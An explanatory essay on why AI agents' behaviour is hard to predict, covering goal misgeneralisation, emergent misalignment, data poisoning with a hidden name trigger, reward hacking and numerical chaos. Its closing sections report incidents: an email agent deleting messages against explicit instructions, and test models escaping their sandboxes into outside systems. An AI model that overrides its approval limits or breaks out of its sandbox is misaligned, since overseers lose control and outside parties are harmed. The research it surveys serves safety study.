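Chess players lose little by being unable to predict a strong program's moves, since every legal move is harmless and only the result matters. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything such a program might do within the game, but knows it won't knock over the board. An agent with access to email, code and payments has many more ways to do harm. Yampolskiy argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are undesirable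 and unsafe.

The office assistant might pay the printer by Friday with money set aside for wages. The engineer would have predicted the outcome correctly, but the firm would be unable to pay its staff. She could forecast the wages account too, but she would then have to think of every outcome that matters, which is the problem of coverage again.

Under Vinge's Principle, people are less sure of what a strong system will do but more sure that it will succeed. A weaker system's steps may also be harder to predict, without any added confidence that it will succeed. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital on systems that are less competent than people overall but search among options that people handle badly. Such a system can surprise its users with its steps and still fail at the task. Present AI agents outperform people at some tasks and are unreliable at others, so an engineer may be unable to predict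 either their steps or whether they will succeed.

### When the goal is not the one assumed

Some outcomes may be predictable even when a system's abilities far exceed those of humans. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Nielsen and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both made this point in reply to Vinge. Nielsen argues that the laws of physics let people rule out some possibilities. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence's values would largely determine what the world becomes, so one might forecast the result by working out what values its makers will have. This forecast works only if the system ends up with the values its makers intended.

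Deep Blue's programmers specified how it should compare positions, so they knew its goal. Developers of learned systems instead score behaviour during training, and Levine notes that the trained system often doesn't adopt that score as its goal, especially when conditions in use differ from those in training. The same training data fit endlessly many goals. If a forecaster assumes the wrong goal, the better the system is at reaching its real one, the more reliably her forecast will fail wherever the two conflict.

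In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square in mazes drawn as text. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In that maze, 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

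In another maze, one of two equally short routes had a key on it, which was useless because the maze had no doors. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half for a model with no preference between the routes. Someone who assumed that the model was only heading for the goal square would have been right that it would usually get there, which it did in 98.9% of runs, but wrong about some of its routes. These results don't show that the model has a lasting goal of collecting keys, because its instructions explained what keys were for, and that alone may have led it to pick them up.

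Forecasters also need to know what the system believes. Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the customer's address. The drone's goal is harmless, but it will set the pizza down in traffic.

A forecaster can predict an agent accurately for a long time without tracking its beliefs. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that predicts which of 24 places an agent is heading for. Removing the part that tracked which places the agent believed were closed hardly reduced the program's accuracy, because the agent never believed more than five were closed. But without that part, the program couldn't predict what the agent would do if it believed a particular place was closed. Similarly, an engineer who has correctly predicted the office assistant's behavior through a year of ordinary use may be unprepared to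 predict it when conditions change.

The engineer also can't infer both the assistant's goal and its beliefs from its behaviour without further assumptions. Levine explains that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal and a model of the world.

### What past behaviour implies about a changed environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much observers can predict about an agent whose goal they know. They assume that the agent has a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that model, where utility is a score from 0 to 1. The observers have full statistics on how each action turned out in one environment. The environment then changes, and both the observers and the agent know how.

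Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable in the new environment if the observers can prove that at least one action is sub-optimal for it under every world model that fits the records. The observers then know that the agent won't take that action, which may be enough if the action is the dangerous one. If they can rule out every action but one, the agent is strongly predictable.

The paper's example is an AI that chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. The AI has exact information about how each treatment turns out in ordinary patients. Doctors want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to normal. Patients fall into five equally common types, but observers can't tell which type a patient is. The table lists the treatments that work for each type.

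| Type | Usual blood pressure | Works without the second drug | Works with it, by world model 1 | Works with it, by world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | B | B | B |
| 2 | Abnormal | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Abnormal | A | B | A |
| 4 | Normal | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Abnormal | Neither | B | A |

Both world models fit the records perfectly, because the records contain nothing about types 2, 3 and 5 at normal pressure. In model 1, B works for 80% of patients taking the second drug and A for 20%, so the AI would choose B. In model 2, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so it would choose A. Observers can't tell which model the AI has, so they can't rule out either treatment.

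### The bound and a worked example

The general bound comes from counting the unseen cases first as complete failures and then as complete successes. For any one action, let *p* be the share of records that have both the new condition and the circumstances of interest, and let *m* be the average utility in those records. Let *q* be the share of records without the new condition. The agent's expected utility for the action in the new environment must then lie between

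*L* = *mp* / (*p* + *q*) and *U* = (*mp* + *q*) / (*p* + *q*).

Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can rule out an action if and only if the best it could do (*U*) is worse than the worst some other action could do (*L*).

If the forecast is about all patients together, *p* + *q* = 1 and the rule becomes simpler. When each case either succeeds or fails, observers can rule out A in favour of B exactly when

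*P*(normal pressure and recovery, given B) + *P*(normal pressure and no recovery, given A) > 1.

In the paper's example the two shares are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.6.

Suppose instead that 90% of patients already have normal pressure. Among those patients, B works for 90% and A for 40%. Out of 100 patients who receive B, 81 have normal pressure and recover, 9 have normal pressure and don't, and 10 have abnormal pressure. Once the second drug makes everyone's pressure normal, anywhere from none to all of those 10 might recover, so B works for 81 to 91 patients. By the same count, A works for 36 to 46. B beats A by at least 35 patients in 100, so observers can predict that the AI will choose B. The result changes if only 40% of patients have normal pressure, even though the treatments work as well for those patients as before.

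| Patients with normal pressure in the records | B works for | A works for | Can observers rule out A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81–91% | 36–46% | Yes |
| 40% | 36–96% | 16–76% | No |

If the treatments don't affect blood pressure and no more than half of the patients had normal pressure, observers can never rule out either treatment, however different the results look. The range predicted for each treatment covers at least half of the scale, so neither range can lie wholly above the other. For a condition that never occurred in the records, each range covers the whole scale. Data from several environments narrow the ranges, but these predictions work best for conditions that were already common in the records.

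### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to agents whose choices fit a world model, but some systems have no such model. Levine imagines connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room gets colder, the thermostat signals for more "heat", and the air conditioner chills the room further.

More capable agents are different. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue goals with up to *n* stages and succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. An observer offers such an agent a choice between two goals, for instance making an event happen at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or more than 30 times. The choice reveals which goal is more achievable. By varying the number, the observer can estimate the event's probability *P* to within

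√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 stages, the error is at most 0.1. The agent's behaviour must therefore contain an accurate model of its environment, though the theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents pursuing only immediate results need no such model.

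*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that, like the office assistant, act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. But *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no agent in a broad class performs uniformly well on all goals unless it is optimal. A world model reconstructed from an agent's behaviour may be wrong where the agent's competence is not established. The assistant could have an accurate model of everyday invoices and a poor one of rare disputes.

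Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent's beliefs about its original environment are exactly right. When they allowed an error of 0.1 in the probabilities, the smallest possible advantage of B over A in their example fell from −0.40 to −0.55. The 90% case above still holds with such an error, because B stays at least 15 points ahead when both shares are reduced by 0.1. The records must also include every action. If the assistant has always paid by bank transfer, they contain no evidence about paying by card.

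Observers also need to know what the change will be. Bellot and colleagues prove that if observers know only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, no record can rule out any action. The bound also does not cover feedback, where an action alters the conditions for later actions, as when an assistant emails the printer, reads the reply and writes again.

Finally, the observers must know what the agent is maximising. Suppose the medical AI has learned its own notion of health, which counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes. Bellot and colleagues show that the smallest possible advantage of B over A is then

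0.9 × *P*(normal pressure and recovery, given B) − 1.

This is negative whatever the records contain, so observers can never rule out A on this assumption alone. The AI might prefer A because it also counts many failed treatments as successes. If observers can also assume that it counts at most 10% of failures as successes, the same reasoning applied to the 90% case gives 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.54 − 1, or about 0.22, and they can rule out A again. They therefore need evidence about how the AI scores failures as well as recoveries. Records can't provide this evidence if the AI's notion of health and the doctors' favour the same treatment.

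## What training leaves undetermined

Training and test results record past behaviour, and systems can produce the same results yet behave very differently in other situations. Developers can accurately forecast some of these results before they train a model, but they find it much harder to work out what the model will do in situations that neither the training nor the tests included.

### Predictable averages and surprising abilities

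A language model's loss is its average error at predicting the next token. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how regularly loss falls as developers add data, computing power and parameters (another name for weights). If all three grow in the right proportions, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Researchers call such relations scaling laws, and a company can use them to estimate the loss of a much more expensive model after training a few small ones.

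Engineers can't tell from a model's loss which tasks it can do. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare the problem to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Later in 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

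Developers can also overlook an ability a model already has. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 trained further for fantasy role-play, and Ganguli and colleagues report that players found ways to make the model discuss any topic.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replies that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the office assistant has to copy a 22-character account number and gets each character right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole number right with probability *p*²². Increasing *p* from 90% to 99% raises the share of perfect copies from about 10% to 80%, which looks like a sudden new ability. Over the same range, the average number of wrong characters falls steadily from 2.2 to 0.22.

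When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong characters, the sudden jumps in performance between smaller and larger models disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave an answer either full marks or none.

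Forecasters can therefore extrapolate the smooth measure and calculate the abrupt one from it. The firm still experiences the jump, because a payment with one wrong character doesn't reach the printer. The scoring rule also doesn't explain every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some discontinuities persist on smooth measures, and that repeated training runs in these cases fall into two separate groups depending on their random starting point.

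### Forecasting particular tasks

Later attempts to forecast performance on particular tasks have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale or jumped. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, although both used some of the same training text.

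Better forecasting methods reduce the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a forecaster that learns from the training histories of many public models instead of assuming a fixed formula. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an earlier sign inside the model to predict when induction heads, small mechanisms that continue a repeated pattern, will appear during training. The predictions passed a test whose terms had been published beforehand.

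Forecasts of this kind extend a past trend, so they can be wrong if the trend changes. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to models that reason at length before answering. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have underestimated later progress.

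As with any outcome prediction, someone also has to choose the task first, so this progress does little for coverage.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

The equation *x* + *y* = 10 doesn't determine *x*, because many pairs of numbers satisfy it. Training has the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

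D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a program that recognises objects in photographs. The copies had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs and on altered versions of them.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Spread between copies (standard deviation) |
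|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies had nearly the same scores on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not predict its score on pixelated ones. A larger program with more training scored higher but had the same problem. So did a program that checks photographs of the retina for disease, when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from its training data.

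Underspecification can cause a fault in one copy of a model but not in another, unlike the more familiar problem of misleading data. One program for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any copy trained on those photographs to get the best test score would learn to use the ink, so an engineer who found the fault in one copy could expect it in the next. With underspecification, a developer who retrains the office assistant's model and gets the same test scores can't assume that it will treat unusual invoices as it did before.

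### Emergent misalignment

Developers often adapt a model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers about killing people and taking over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

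The frequency of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The effect isn't limited to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had the same effect, even though the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad answers to copy. Rewarding hacks on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage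 of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

To explain the misalignment, Wang and colleagues used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after the harmful training. One, which they labelled a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that the model had already learned to represent toxic characters from its original training text, and that the flawed examples made it act more like one. Further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

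In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found further support in a 14-billion-parameter model. When Nadaf blocked a persona structure that existed before fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. This also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning had taught, so the experiment doesn't show that one can remove the misalignment and keep that behaviour.

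It is less clear whether a given model will be affected. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In three others it appeared with one random seed and not with another, so the model and data alone did not determine the outcome.

Schreiber and Goldstein regard the effect as an avoidable result of training for too long. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the task before they became measurably misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the open models, was still safe at step 8 of 40, when it had learned at least 93% of the task with either seed. But developers can stop at the right moment only if they are already testing for misalignment, because they have no particular reason to stop at step 8 if they watch only the coding score.

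### Clean data that strengthens bad data

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which developers cannot avoid such effects by testing each batch of training data separately or by diluting bad examples with good ones.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of them. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output, even when the output seems unrelated to the trait, provided both models start from the same weights. In this experiment, however, the copy never answered in German.

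Clarke and colleagues next mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the result.

Their explanation is that the original lists leave it unclear what the German goes with. Every example has both the number task and the name Michael, and training tends to link the trait to the task, because that takes a smaller change to the model. Ordinary conversation contains no number lists, so the German never appears. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simplified model of this process, the share of the trait that the copy shows when someone mentions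 Michael is

1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*)),

where *p* is the number of poisoned examples (those meant to pass on the trait), *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name.

With the paper's illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a share of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The formula reproduces the general pattern but doesn't explain why another small model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

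A second experiment involved reward hacking. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating paired with an instruction to cheat, hoping that the model will cheat only when asked. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it was only 4.5%, so a developer who tested the model without the instruction to cheat would have missed the increase.

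These experiments show that two batches of data can together produce a hidden behaviour even when each passes a test separately. The experiments used small models and data that the researchers constructed, so they don't show how often this happens by accident.

### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, believes that no amount of testing can solve this problem. He sets out his argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). It has four steps:

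1. People can put a language model in an effectively unlimited number of situations, so there is no limit to the number of functions (rules connecting situations to behaviour) that it might have learned.
2. Researchers can observe the model in only a tiny share of those situations.
3. For any acceptable function that fits their observations, infinitely many unacceptable ones fit them equally well.
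4. The observations therefore can't establish which function the model has learned.

Arvan compares two rules a model could be following. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Every test result before then fits both rules. That date has now passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one. He thinks studying a model's internal workings doesn't help, since researchers can examine those in only a limited number of situations too. Some of the most important situations, such as giving a model real control of critical infrastructure, are also impossible to test safely.

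The argument adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green".

Goodman's puzzle and Arvan's argument both apply to every prediction from experience. All the load tests ever done on a bridge are consistent with the rule that it will hold until 2030 and then collapse, but engineers still have good reason to trust the bridge. Arvan proposes managing AI as societies manage people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. This also depends on incentives continuing to work as they have in the past. If his argument ruled out trust based on testing, it would also rule out trust based on deterrence.

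The number of unacceptable functions does not determine how likely a model is to learn one. Infinitely many possibilities can share a total probability of 1%, if the first has 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and so on. To show that a model has probably learned an unacceptable function, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each function that fits the training data.

The observations fit "green" and "grue" equally well, so choosing "green" requires a further assumption. Preferring the simpler idea may not settle the choice, because a person who grew up with the word "grue" might find it simpler. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, proposes defining the complexity of a theory's assumptions together with what people can measure directly. Predictions about AI agents also need extra assumptions. For example, the bounds that Bellot and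 colleagues derived from observed behaviour depend on knowing what the agent is trying to maximise.

Arvan's case is stronger for language models than for bridges, partly because models can, as he notes, recognise when researchers are testing them. Models also learn rules with odd exceptions, which are the kind of function he has in mind. Clarke and colleagues deliberately used ordinary training methods to produce one such rule, "Answer in English unless the user mentions Michael".

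But the model learned that exception from a difference between one part of its training data and another. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the examples, the German disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment they tried. A rule about lying after a certain date would need a similar source, or some other reason for training to favour it. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about differences within their own data, such as whether an automatic check covered a given answer, than about arbitrary dates.

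### How strongly training favours one outcome

Training favours some ways of generalising over others, though not always the ones developers want. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could have learned to write insecure code and otherwise behave normally. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that the solution in which the model becomes broadly misaligned is more stable and has a lower loss than this narrow one. If such tendencies are regular enough, engineers can use them to make forecasts.

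Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this by training five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measuring how often they gave it on others. They put the rates on the probit scale, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On this scale the two rates followed a straight line:

rate on the new subject = *α* + *β* × rate on the training subject.

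If *α* were −0.8 and *β* were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe advice on 50% of the training subject's questions would do so on about 21% of the new subject's. If it gave unsafe advice on 84% of the training subject's questions, it would do so on about 42% of the new subject's.

For models trained on medical questions and tested on do-it-yourself questions, one line accounted for 97% of the variation across all five models. Forecasting results for a model not used to fit the line was harder. The typical forecast then accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% in sycophancy. For one pair of subjects, OLMo-3-7B hardly followed the common pattern, with a slope (*β*) of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

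Developers have some control over the slope. Changing the speed or length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so a model that spread less unsafe advice had also learned less of it. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter. In the medical example, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three layers.

Some effects of training may be predictable before it starts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that behaviour learned under a special instruction spread more widely if earlier training had made the model act much the same with that instruction as without it.

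These results count against the claim that behaviour outside the tests is beyond prediction. But the researchers had already named the behaviours and chosen the subjects, and they needed measurements from other models before they could make the forecasts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a more general approach, in which developers write down what they want as many separate requirements, train on some and test on others. They prove how much independent testing is needed for rigorous evidence about the listed requirements. For the office assistant, these might include paying only what the firm owes and never sending bank details to strangers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open whether the assistant will also respect a requirement that nobody wrote down.

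## Why small faults can have large effects

The effect of a very small change can surprise even an engineer who knows how a system usually behaves. A rounding difference, a reworded customer request, a sentence missing from the prompt, or a wrong setting can produce a result very different from the usual one.

Sometimes a small fault grows, which is called amplification. If the office assistant writes one wrong word in an email, its next words have to fit that word, and by the last paragraph it may have agreed to something the firm never intended. At other times a small fault only removes a barrier. If someone switches off the 500-euro limit, the assistant can pay a fraudulent 9,000-euro invoice that the limit would have blocked. The loss is large because the invoice was large and the assistant was already going to try to pay it.

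When a fault grows, its effect can depend on details too small to measure, so two nearly identical faults may have different effects. But losing a barrier tends to have the same kind of effect however it is lost, and an engineer can ask beforehand what the system would do without it.

### Rounding and near-ties

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The chips that run language models split long sums into parts, and the order of addition can vary with the type of chip and how many requests it is handling at once.

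A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Usually one token scores well above the rest, and a small error in the last digits of a score doesn't affect which token comes first. But when the top two tokens are nearly tied, the same error can switch their order. The model then uses the chosen token to compute the next one, so all the text that follows can change too.

Suppose rounding differences between two runs on the same prompt have a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the choice of each token, independently of the others. The chance that rounding changes none of the first 1,000 tokens is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the two runs have about a 63% chance of differing somewhere in those tokens.

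| Length of text | Chance of a difference if rounding changes 1 token in 1,000 | Chance if it changes 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 tokens | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |

These rates are only illustrations, because the real rate depends on how often near-ties occur. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied how tiny changes affect the internal workings of two models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A model first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. The researchers altered these numbers in minute steps and compared the change in the model's final internal state with the size of each step. The median change was exactly zero in both models, because rounding erased most of the steps. A few steps changed the state so much that the average ratio of change to step size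 ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million.

Those ratios are huge mainly because the steps were so small. Even the largest total shift that Islam and colleagues measured was about 0.015, which matters mostly when two tokens are already nearly tied. They created such a case by taking the prompt "The capital of France is", which normally has a clear answer, and adjusting its numbers until two tokens nearly tied. They then tested a fine grid of points around the tie. Roughly 16% of neighbouring points gave different next tokens, although the points differed by only one part in ten billion. If one smooth boundary had separated the two answers, fewer than 1% of neighbours would have differed.

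The 16% figure applies only near a tie that the researchers created on purpose. Storing more digits moved the effect to smaller scales but did not remove it. Islam and colleagues also conjecture that rounding explains why some systems of cooperating agents fail on 23% to 31% of tasks, but they did not test any such systems.

### How one different word spreads

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied what happens to the text afterwards. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters that reasons in writing before it answers, and set it to always choose the highest-scoring token so that chance played no part. They ran it on pairs of prompts whose numbers differed by about one rounding step.

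In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with the same words. At first they differed only in the model's internal numbers, and that difference sometimes shrank. Eventually one token differed, and the two texts diverged quickly after that.

The researchers also limited how much earlier text the model could use. When each token could draw only on itself, the texts never separated. With a window of medium length, the altered prompt fell outside the window before it had changed any token, so the texts stayed identical. They separated again when the window was long enough to include the prompt. The difference therefore spreads through attention, the part of the model that lets earlier text influence later text. Engineers can't simply remove attention, because it also lets the model follow instructions from earlier in the conversation.

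This is amplification in the strict sense, and it limits how well engineers can predict a system's actions. It affects engineers who rely on exact repetition, such as those who run a copy of the office assistant before a large payment. If the copy runs on a different type of chip, it may round differently and produce a different tool call from the same prompt and random numbers. For most users, rounding adds little uncertainty, since many models already choose tokens partly by chance.

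Jaca and colleagues measured how far apart the texts were, which doesn't show whether their conclusions agreed. Two emails to a print shop, for example, can have no sentence in common and still propose the same time for a call. A changed token does the most damage when it determines what the system does, such as a digit of an account number or the choice between paying and asking first.

### Small changes to a question

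Repeated tests on the same questions show how much a model's answers vary. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. A variant may change names, clause order or the layout of a picture without changing the difficulty. Every model answered every question six times.

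The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their scores fell when the test required consistency:

| What the model has to do | Average for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Answer a question correctly once | 96.9% |
| Answer the same question correctly four times out of four | 95.5% |
| Answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each | 85.8% |

Repeating a question lowered these models' scores only slightly, so their answers were fairly stable even if the wording varied. Most of the drop came from adding the variants. Part of that drop is expected, because a model with a 95.5% chance of answering each of four unrelated questions correctly would get all four right only about 83% of the time. Surprisingly, the twelve best models did hardly better on related questions, scoring only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher on whole families than they would have if their errors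 on the four questions had been independent.

An engineer who has tested the assistant on one version of a request therefore knows less than she might think about how it will handle a close variant. In 61% to 85% of the question families where one of these twelve models failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly on every try.

These failures follow a pattern, though. In one family of questions about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got 78 of their 108 answers to that variant wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined. Someone who had seen a few models fail it could have predicted that the next one probably would too.

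The percentages don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Misread pictures caused about 73% of the wrong answers, so an assistant that handles only text should do better. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try.

Changing a setting can affect a model's answers as much as changing the question. With many models, the operator can choose how long the model reasons before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 35.3% of the families on low effort and 67.6% on the highest effort. On both settings it got at least one answer right in almost every family, so a test that allowed several attempts would not have shown the difference.

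Here a small change turns a right answer into a wrong one in a single step. The effect is larger when more answers all have to be right, as with the 22 characters of the account number.

### An instruction that dropped out

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her main email account. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", as TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

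Yue's real inbox was much larger than the test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* links the failure to context compaction, which shortens a prompt that has grown too long. The Codex harness also does this. According to Yue's account in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), during compaction the agent lost the instruction to wait for approval.

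She wasn't certain this was the whole cause. Before the incident, she had removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but she wrote that she might have missed something. Accounts of the damage also differ. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete them.

The approval rule existed only as a sentence in the prompt. If Yue's explanation is right, the fault removed that sentence, and the agent went ahead with the job it already had. More weeks with the small inbox would not have revealed the problem, because that inbox never filled the prompt. An engineer who knew that the harness shortened long prompts could have predicted that an instruction would eventually be lost, and could have checked with a larger inbox. Predicting which instruction would be lost would have been harder.

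### A connection that should have been closed

A wrong setting had more serious results in tests of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, gives the company's first account. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers by having it retrieve a secret, called the flag, from a machine in a fictional setting. The prompts said the models had no internet access but didn't specify which systems were off limits. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, the machines did have internet access. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, because the tests measure what a model can do without them.

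On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The incidents involved six runs and three models, and the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

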